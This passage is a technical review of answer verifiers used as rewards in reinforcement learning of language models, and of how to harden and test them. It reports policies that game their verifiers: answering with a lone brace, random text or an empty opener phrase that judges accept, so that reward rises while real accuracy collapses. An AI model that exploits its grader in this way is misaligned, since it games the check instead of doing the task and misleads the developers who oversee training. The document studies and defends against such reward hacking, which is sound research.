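The developers also re-judged responses from GRPO runs that used Prime Verifier as the reward. On average, about 20% of responses were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the questions, while the language models did so for 35%. About 15% of questions therefore had at least one correct response but produced no update.

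Calling two large models on every rejected answer would take too much compute during training, so the developers fine-tuned a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 159,000 labelled answers. The result, TinyV, takes the question, the reference and the extracted answer and returns "True" or "False". It adds about 6% to the training time. A version that reasons before answering performed about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7.

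The table compares training on the same questions with and without TinyV.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
| MATH-500 | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
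| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

Most of Qwen2.5-7B's 2.6-point average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the developers chose because Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers to them. Its average gain on the other three benchmarks is 0.2 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gains an average of 1.6 points on those three, mostly from AMC, where the scores imply a difference of four questions out of 83.

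A language model graded HardVerify-Math, so some of the gain there could come from answers that only a language model would accept. Prime Verifier graded the other three benchmarks, which could hide improvements in answers it can't parse. The training questions were ones Prime Verifier had already misgraded, so these gains are probably closer to a best case than a typical one.

Cai and colleagues had less success with TinyV, which did worse than the rules alone on three of their four models. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's developers did not report its false positive rate, so it is hard to tell whether wrongly accepted answers caused the difference.

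### One policy with different verifiers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, a revised version of the audit paper discussed earlier, trained Qwen2.5-7B with several sources of reward. One was Math-Verify alone. The hybrids in the table each added a model of about 1.5 billion parameters to re-check Math-Verify's rejections:

- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, used off the shelf;
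- R1-Distill-Verifier, the same model after Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o;
- general-verifier, which another team had fine-tuned for checking answers.

All three are *generative* verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The first two columns give average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on the named dataset. The last column gives accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

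| Source of reward | DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Hybrid, off the shelf | 57.3 | not run | not run |
| Hybrid, general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Hybrid, R1-Distill-Verifier | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The off-the-shelf hybrid gained 2.3 points over Math-Verify for 25.7% more training time. The largest part of that gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions, although Huang and colleagues averaged it over 32 attempts at each one. General-verifier gained 3.6 points on science, where Math-Verify misses more than half of the correct answers. (The same team built general-verifier and the science dataset, so the verifier may suit it unusually well.)

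R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the off-the-shelf model before training began, but training with it produced worse policies. The score of 55.6 for its run also overstates how well that run went, because the mathematics columns report each run's best checkpoint and this run later collapsed.

To detect the problem, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The training reward and GPT-4o's scores stayed close until about step 450. The reward then surged, while GPT-4o's scores fell steeply towards the end of the run. The two diverged in the same way at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on the science data. The results of Moya and colleagues imply that, without GPT-4o's scores, the surge in reward could have been mistaken for progress.

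### A single brace and a page of random characters

The policy had found that R1-Distill-Verifier accepted single characters, such as `{`, and long strings of random text. When asked for 1/10 + 2/20 + 3/30, which is 0.3, the policy answered `{`. In its reasoning, the verifier took 0.3 from the reference answer in its prompt, treated `{` as the set {0.3}, and accepted it because it concluded that a set with one element is equivalent to that element.

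Neither exploit depends on the question, so each success makes the policy more likely to try it on other questions. The rule-based stage offers no protection, because when it correctly rejects `{`, the answer goes to the model to re-check.

Huang and colleagues then tested several verifiers with 13 kinds of deceptive answer, using 471 questions. The table shows how often three of the verifiers accepted these answers.

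| Verifier | Symbols | Random text | Average over 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 23.6% | 20.8% | 12.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier | 29.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Fine-tuning made the checking model easier to fool on average but roughly halved its acceptance of random text, one of the two exploits that later appeared in training. The off-the-shelf model was also easy to fool, but the policy trained with it didn't exploit it. Huang and colleagues suggest that this policy was too weak to find the model's faults. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy with the same starting point exploited the fine-tuned model. With so few runs, the difference may be due to chance.

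The prompts may also have mattered. Huang and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Verifier the original question. In their audit, the off-the-shelf model received only the two answers and an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string. If they kept those prompts for the training runs, the comparison mixes the effects of fine-tuning and the prompt.

### Why xVerify held up

xVerify is a *discriminative* verifier, meaning that it gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. Huang and colleagues propose two reasons for its robustness. First, a deceptive answer has no intermediate reasoning to steer. Second, training it only to separate right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore superficial features, whereas a generative verifier also has to learn to produce text.

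In a DeepScaleR run with xVerify-3B in the hybrid, the reward never exceeded GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004 at the reported checkpoints, and AIME 2024 accuracy reached 21.7%, compared with a best of 20.4% for the off-the-shelf hybrid. This is encouraging, but it is a single run that ended at step 550, only about 100 steps after the other verifier failed. xVerify also has twice as many parameters as R1-Distill-Verifier and different training data, so the run doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

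A model's direct verdict is not enough by itself. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that general-purpose models also approve empty responses when they answer without reasoning first. Asking for reasoning and taking a majority vote lowered the average error rate of Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%.

### Approval for saying nothing

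Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when a training run with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only a phrase that announces a solution, and the judge accepted the phrase. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the policy's outputs became the same short phrase.

They then tested ten trivial responses, including blank spaces, punctuation marks and opening phrases, on five sets of questions. None of the responses contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive.

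| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The highest rate matters more than the average for training, because a single response that fools the grader is enough for a policy to exploit. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the trusted grader in their runs, so if it wrongly accepted some of the policy's exploits, the real decline was larger than they measured.

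Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined low false positive rates with good agreement with GPT-4o, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter judges were easier to fool. Huang and colleagues' tests seem to contradict this, since Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of their deceptive answers. The prompt probably explains much of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the judge had little to do except compare the response with the reference, and Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH and from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K.

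This is an easy fix for mathematics, but it doesn't work everywhere. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-domain questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. Zhao and colleagues warn that a judge often needs to see the question to assess answers outside mathematics.

### What the second stage sees

In a hybrid, the model checks only the answers that the rules reject. As the policy improves, the rules accept more answers, so the model is called less often and checking takes less compute. But almost every wrong answer still reaches the model, so the hybrid's false positive rate on those answers is at least as high as the model's.

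In Huang and colleagues' audit data for DeepScaleR, only about 70 of every 1,000 answers that Math-Verify rejected were correct. The off-the-shelf verifier would recover about 35 of those and wrongly accept about 15 of the 930 incorrect answers.

The effect on $J$, the measure of checker quality from the theory of random errors, shows how much room there is. Let $\beta$ be the share of correct answers that the rules reject, $s$ the share of those that the model recovers, and $a$ the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. If the rules never accept a wrong answer, then

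$$J_{\text{hybrid}} - J_{\text{rules}} = \beta s - a$$

On DeepScaleR, $\beta$ is about 0.06 and $s$ about 0.5, so the second stage helps only while $a$ stays below about 3%. On the audited answers, $a$ was about 1.6%. Math-Verify rejects 53% of correct answers in the science data, so with the same recovery rate, the second stage would help there as long as $a$ stayed below about 27%. A second stage is therefore more useful in science than in ordinary mathematics, where it can easily do more harm than good.

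However, $a$ changes during training. By the same calculation, R1-Distill-Verifier accepted about 2% of wrong answers in the audit, below its limit of about 3.5%. The collapse still happened because the policy later produced answers very different from those in the audit.

Exact matching mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, while model verifiers more often err by accepting wrong ones, so adding a model exchanges one kind of error for the other. One exception is the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones in tests cited by Gupta and Joshi.

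### Stronger and hardened verifiers

A verifier's accuracy before training is a rough guide to whether it will work as a reward. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But above some level, more accuracy may add little. In another study, xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify at classifying answers but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

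*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak and a strong verifier on medical and science tasks, where the verifier checks a response against a list of criteria instead of a single answer. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of judges on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. The strong verifier reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the medical criteria for which the policy newly got credit during training under that verifier, with no upward trend. Gupta and Joshi report that this share rose from 39% to 65% under a weak medical judge.

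Another approach is to train the verifier on responses that fool it. To build Master-RM, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled these fragments wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The fragments did not include any of the ten trivial responses they used for testing. Master-RM-7B agreed with human labels about as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply learned to reject more answers. But they tested it only on fixed responses, most of which resemble the fragments it was trained on, and did not train a policy against it.

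A later study summarised by Gupta and Joshi tested a hardened judge during training. With the original judge, 5 of 10 runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses and within about 170 steps. Fine-tuning the judge on short strings that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets and cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42. A new search still found strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

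## Stricter parsing and adversarial tests before training

A rule-based checker is easier to test than a model verifier because it is a short program that normally gives the same response the same verdict. Developers can run it on invented responses without a GPU and fix its faults before a policy learns to exploit them.

### A loose checker beside a strict one

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested checkers this way in five steps:

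1. Write seed tasks with known answers. For mathematics, Ray used simple arithmetic.
2. Generate responses by mutation and label each one right or wrong. Some mutations leave out the answer marker or give two contradictory answers. Others write the right answer as an equivalent fraction, or put it after wrong reasoning.
3. Run every response through a loose checker and a strict one.
4. Save both verdicts alongside the label.
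5. Calculate error rates from the saved records.

Ray advises developers to inspect the responses that the loose checker accepts and the strict one rejects, add checks for the faults they find, and repeat the test with new mutations. For example, if the correct answer is 72 and a response reads "There are 72 tiles in 6 rows. Final answer: 12," a loose checker that takes the first number accepts it, while a strict one that takes the marked answer rejects it.

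Ray ran the mathematics test with ten random seeds, using 200 responses per run, 120 of them wrong. Ray also added the strict checker's rules one at a time to see which ones mattered.

| Checker | Wrong responses accepted, out of 120 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the first number anywhere | 100 | 83.3% |
| Also requires a final-answer marker | 28 | 23.3% |
| Also rejects contradictory final answers | 28 | 23.3% |
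| Also parses numbers tightly | 0 | 0% |

The contradiction check appears to add nothing here, possibly because it was added after the marker requirement, which had probably already removed the contradictory responses. If the check had been added first, it might have been credited with removing them.

The 83.3% is little evidence of how checkers perform in real use, because Ray planted the bugs and then wrote mutations to trigger them. The 0% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the strict checker and the labels follow the same definition of a valid response, so a mistake in that definition would not show up as an error.

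Ray also ran two simple optimisers that chose among response templates using only the reward as feedback. Under the loose mathematics checker, one optimiser reached an average reward of 0.97, but the strict checker accepted only 17% of its responses. When the strict checker supplied the reward instead, the average reward was 0.91 and 91% of responses passed. The runs used no language model, and the templates already included exploits, so the results show that reward feedback can select an exploit but not that a policy would discover one.

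### What strictness costs

Ray then ran 100 arithmetic responses, 60 of them wrong, through two checkers built on existing libraries. One was Math-Verify, and the other used the symbolic mathematics library SymPy with a stricter rule for final answers.

| | Math-Verify | SymPy-based checker |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong responses accepted | 10 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Correct responses rejected | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
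| All responses accepted | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Responses it could parse (coverage) | 90 of 100 | 76 of 100 |

Both checkers accepted all 40 correct responses in this set. The ten lost acceptances were therefore exactly the ten false positives, and every response that the SymPy-based checker failed to parse was wrong. Ray presents the lower acceptance and coverage as a tradeoff for fewer false positives, but here they didn't exclude any correct responses.

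The narrower checker could still reject a policy's correct answers if they are written in forms it can't read, and 40 correct responses are too few to rule that out. Even if those 40 were a random sample of the policy's correct answers, finding no rejections would be compatible with a false negative rate of up to about 7%.

The ten false positives are debatable too. In all of them, the right number appeared in the prose without the marker that Ray's definition requires. A designer who doesn't insist on a marker might count some of them as correct.

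Coverage still needs reporting, as Xin recommends. Ray tested jsonschema, a library that validates structured data, on 80 wrong tool calls and found that its false positive rate and coverage were both zero.

Evidence from other kinds of checker suggests that the harm done by stricter checking depends on the rule. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of software-repair tasks in which language models wrote new tests to replace weak ones. Of the new tests, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference fix. In another study they cite, hardening the graders for agent tasks cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

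Abrich (2026) reports in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* that AppWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate software, accepted runs in which the agent made a requested change twice. Abrich added one rule per task template to count the changes. With these rules, the checker rejected all six planted duplicates and still passed every correct run.

A new rule does no harm if every correct response follows it. For example, a checker can safely reject `72/5` when the reference is 72, but requiring a marker would also reject some correct responses that leave it out.

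### Several markers and one rule for conflicts

Requiring the marker removed most of the false positives in Ray's sequence. The same requirement produced the large format gains that Chang and colleagues measured on GSM8K, where the untrained models often left out the hash signs.

A compromise is to ask for one marker in the prompt but accept several. NVIDIA's *Equivalence Match*, a guide to writing checkers for its NeMo Gym training environments, describes a multiple-choice checker that reads boxes, "Answer:" lines and patterns supplied with the dataset. A correct answer with no marker still gets no reward, but the policy gains less reward from learning one particular marker.

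Accepting several markers makes it more likely that a response marks two different answers, so the checker needs a rule for conflicts:

- *Accept if any marked answer matches.* This invites exploitation, because a policy can mark every number from 1 to 100.
- *Reject any conflict.* Ray's strict checker does this. It stops a policy from listing guesses but also gives no reward to a model that marks a wrong answer and then corrects it.
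- *Use the last marked answer.* NVIDIA recommends this, so that an answer marked during the working doesn't count.

The last-answer rule seems the best default for policies that check their own work, since it rewards corrections and gives no credit for earlier guesses. The checker has to grade the last answer in the response, whichever marker it follows. Chang and colleagues found responses with a correct answer in a box and then a wrong one after the hash signs. A checker that looks for a box first, and tries the hash signs only if it finds none, accepts those responses.

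Parsing mistakes are easy to make. NVIDIA's sample code for multiple-choice questions uses Python's `search` function, which returns the first match, contrary to the advice further down the same page.

### Choosing questions that are easy to check

Another approach is to keep the checker simple and change the questions. To avoid errors from parsing formulas, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept or rewrote questions so that every answer was an integer. Their dataset, described in *DAPO*, the report that introduced the training method of that name, has about 17,000 questions.

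Their worked example asks for the smallest possible $x$ when

$$x^2+y^2-22x-16y+113=0$$

The stored answer is $11-2\sqrt{6}$. A language model rewrote the question to say that the answer has the form $k-m\sqrt{n}$, where $k$, $m$ and $n$ are integers, and to ask for $k+m+n$. The new reference answer is $11+2+6=19$.

The stored answer is wrong. Completing the squares gives $(x-11)^2+(y-8)^2=72$, so the smallest $x$ is $11-\sqrt{72}=11-6\sqrt{2}$. By coincidence, $11+6+2$ is also 19, so the converted question has the right reference answer.

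Adding the coefficients discards information, so a policy that derives $11-2\sqrt{6}$ by mistake still earns the reward. The conversion can also create false negatives. The rewritten question doesn't require the square root to be in simplest form, so $11-\sqrt{72}$ also fits the pattern, with $m=1$ and $n=72$. A model that uses this form answers 84 and gets no credit.

Yu and colleagues write that the language model's rewrites were satisfactory in most cases, but they give no error rate. Their trained model scored 50% on AIME 2024, whose answers are also integers. Their breakdown of the gains behind that score doesn't list the conversion to integers separately, so its contribution is unknown.

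In *Kimi k1.5*, the Kimi Team (2025) removed multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions instead of rewriting them. For general question answering, they also asked a model to guess each answer without any reasoning, and removed the question if any of eight guesses was right.

If each guess has an independent chance $g$ of being right, the probability of removing the question is

$$1-(1-g)^8$$

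The chance of removal is 90% for a question the model answers by guessing randomly among four options, and 0.8% if it guesses among 1,000 integers. The filter also removes questions that the model can answer without writing out its working. If it can do that half the time, the chance of removal is 99.6%.

The Kimi Team wanted to avoid rewarding correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. The filter reduces how often guesses are rewarded, but it doesn't help the checker detect such answers.

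Both approaches can also be combined with symbolic checking. *MiMo* (2025) describes using a language model to filter out proof and multiple-choice questions and then using Math-Verify to grade the rest.

This filtering narrows the range of problems the policy is trained on. It removes proofs and questions whose answers are sentences, and converting answers to integers also excludes sets, intervals and functions that have no natural numerical form. The losses would be greatest in subjects such as science, where rule-based checkers reject the most correct answers.

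### Matching rules and known models

NVIDIA advises developers to use the narrowest rule that still accepts every valid answer. Exact matching suits multiple-choice letters, and normalised matching suits text in which only formatting varies. Floating-point results need a numeric tolerance, and formulas need symbolic comparison. NVIDIA also recommends extracting the answer and comparing it in separate steps, so that developers can tell a missing answer from a wrong one in the logs.

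The guide's sample numeric code accepts differences of up to one part in a million. With this tolerance, the off-by-one error that Xin found at reference answers of 10,000 would occur at about one million instead. The guide recommends choosing a tolerance for each task based on its units and expected precision, rather than using one tolerance for everything.

An easy way to test the whole checker is to use it to score models of known ability. NVIDIA's *Add a benchmark* calls this reward profiling and recommends a mixture of open and closed models, including some that reason at length and some that don't. If a strong closed model scores below a weaker open one, the code may have a bug. Developers should then read some of each model's failures. In separate advice on reinforcement learning, NVIDIA recommends profiling the reward on the current model before updating its weights.

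An implausible ranking of models can also reveal false positives. For example, the train-puzzle checker rated GPT-5 Nano above GPT-5. But a fault that affects every model equally doesn't change the ranking.

### A test list for a numeric checker

A checker for questions with exact numerical answers might accept an answer in a box, after four hash signs or after "Answer:", and use whichever comes last. It would then remove surrounding spaces, dollar signs, a final full stop and correctly placed thousands commas. All the remaining text would have to form one number, which the checker would compare exactly with the reference.

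The tests below cover the categories NVIDIA recommends, such as near misses and multiple markers, and are based on faults found in real checkers where possible.

| Response | Reference | Expected reward | Fault the test can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `\boxed{1250}` | `1250` | 1 | Basic extraction fails |
| `\boxed{1,250}` | `1250` | 1 | Commas remain |
| `#### 1250.` | `1250` | 1 | The full stop becomes part of the number |
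| `#### $1250` | `1250` | 1 | The pattern can't read a dollar sign |
| `Answer: 1250.00` | `1250` | 1 | The code compares strings, not numbers |
| `\boxed{72}`, then 400 characters of checking | `72` | 1 | The code searches only the end of the response |
| `\boxed{12}`, then `\boxed{72}` | `72` | 1 | The first marker wins |
| `\boxed{72}`, then `#### 12` | `72` | 0 | A box outranks a later answer |
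| `\boxed{10001}` | `10000` | 0 | Relative tolerance of 0.0001 |
| `\boxed{1000001}` | `1000000` | 0 | Relative tolerance of 0.000001 |
| `#### 72/5` | `72` | 0 | Parsing stops at the slash |
| `\boxed{1,23}` | `123` | 0 | The code deletes every comma |
| `\boxed{72 or 12}` | `72` | 0 | The code picks one of two answers |
| `72 tiles in 6 rows` | `72` | 0 | The code accepts unmarked numbers |
| `\boxed{}` | `0` | 0 | An empty answer becomes zero |
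| `\boxed{nan}` | `72` | 0 | Invalid numbers pass |
| `\boxed{72` | `72` | 0 | The code accepts an unfinished answer |

Some of these expectations are design choices. A designer who wants to accept unmarked answers should change that row before training, rather than after seeing which choice scores better.

The checker should also return a reason for each zero, such as "mismatch", "no answer", "cut off" or "crash", because the distinction can affect training. Yu and colleagues initially penalised responses that reached the length limit, although the reasoning up to that point might have been sound. Excluding those responses from the update raised the AIME 2024 score from 30% to 36%.

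If a question permits rounding, its tolerance can be stored with the reference answer, and the checker can be tested with answers inside and outside that tolerance. Tests that use only obvious errors can make a checker look more reliable than it is. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes shifting a number by 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 1.01, 1.1, 2 and 10 times the tolerance. For a reference of 12.70 and a tolerance of 0.005, the checker should accept 12.7025, 12.7045 and 12.70495, and reject 12.70505, 12.7055, 12.71 and 12.75.

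That study's checker made no errors on these stress tests after its developers adjusted the tolerances in response to them. An audit of 1,200 cases is therefore more informative, and in it the checker's verdict differed from the expected one nine times.

The test list may have gaps. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs that check agents' work, evaluates its test suites by breaking the checker, for example by removing a required condition, after which at least one test should give a different verdict. In the list above, changing "last marker" to "first marker" should make the seventh test fail. The benchmark also compares each suite against checkers that accept everything, reject everything or demand an exact match.

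Even a good list of tests covers only the mistakes its writer anticipated. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes abandoning hand-written tests for its checkers, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had written a separate checker for each theorem and judging their code was slow and subjective. One of the researchers instead judged 177 outputs from trained models and found that the checkers were right about 99 of the 101 they had accepted and 74 of the 76 they had rejected.

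For an ordinary answer checker, a list of adversarial tests works well together with a sample of the policy's real responses. The list catches known bugs before training, and the sample shows which forms of answer the policy uses. Developers need to repeat the sampling during training because those forms change.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that studies rarely describe their checkers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. Their reporting protocol, published in October 2026, includes the following items for training with an answer key.

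| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version, extraction settings and coverage, with the evaluation grader listed separately |
| Checker errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, or $J$ with an interval; whether the errors are random or systematic; the share of invalid responses; adversarial tests of any model verifier |
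| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward; the best and final checkpoints; variation between seeds; accuracy with one attempt and with several |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random and format-only rewards; questions newer than the model; results by question and category |
| Data and release | An audit of the reference answers; the checker's verdicts and the code |

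The protocol also warns against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, as a sign that training is healthy.

Measuring the error rates takes a moderate amount of labelling. With 400 randomly chosen correct responses and a false negative rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3 percentage points. False positives need more care because they are rare. If a checker rejects all 300 randomly chosen wrong responses, its false positive rate could still be about 1%, which is enough for a policy to find an exploit.

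Lyu's results suggest also scoring the untrained and trained models with a second, more lenient extractor, which the protocol doesn't explicitly call for, and reporting the share of responses in which each extractor finds an answer.
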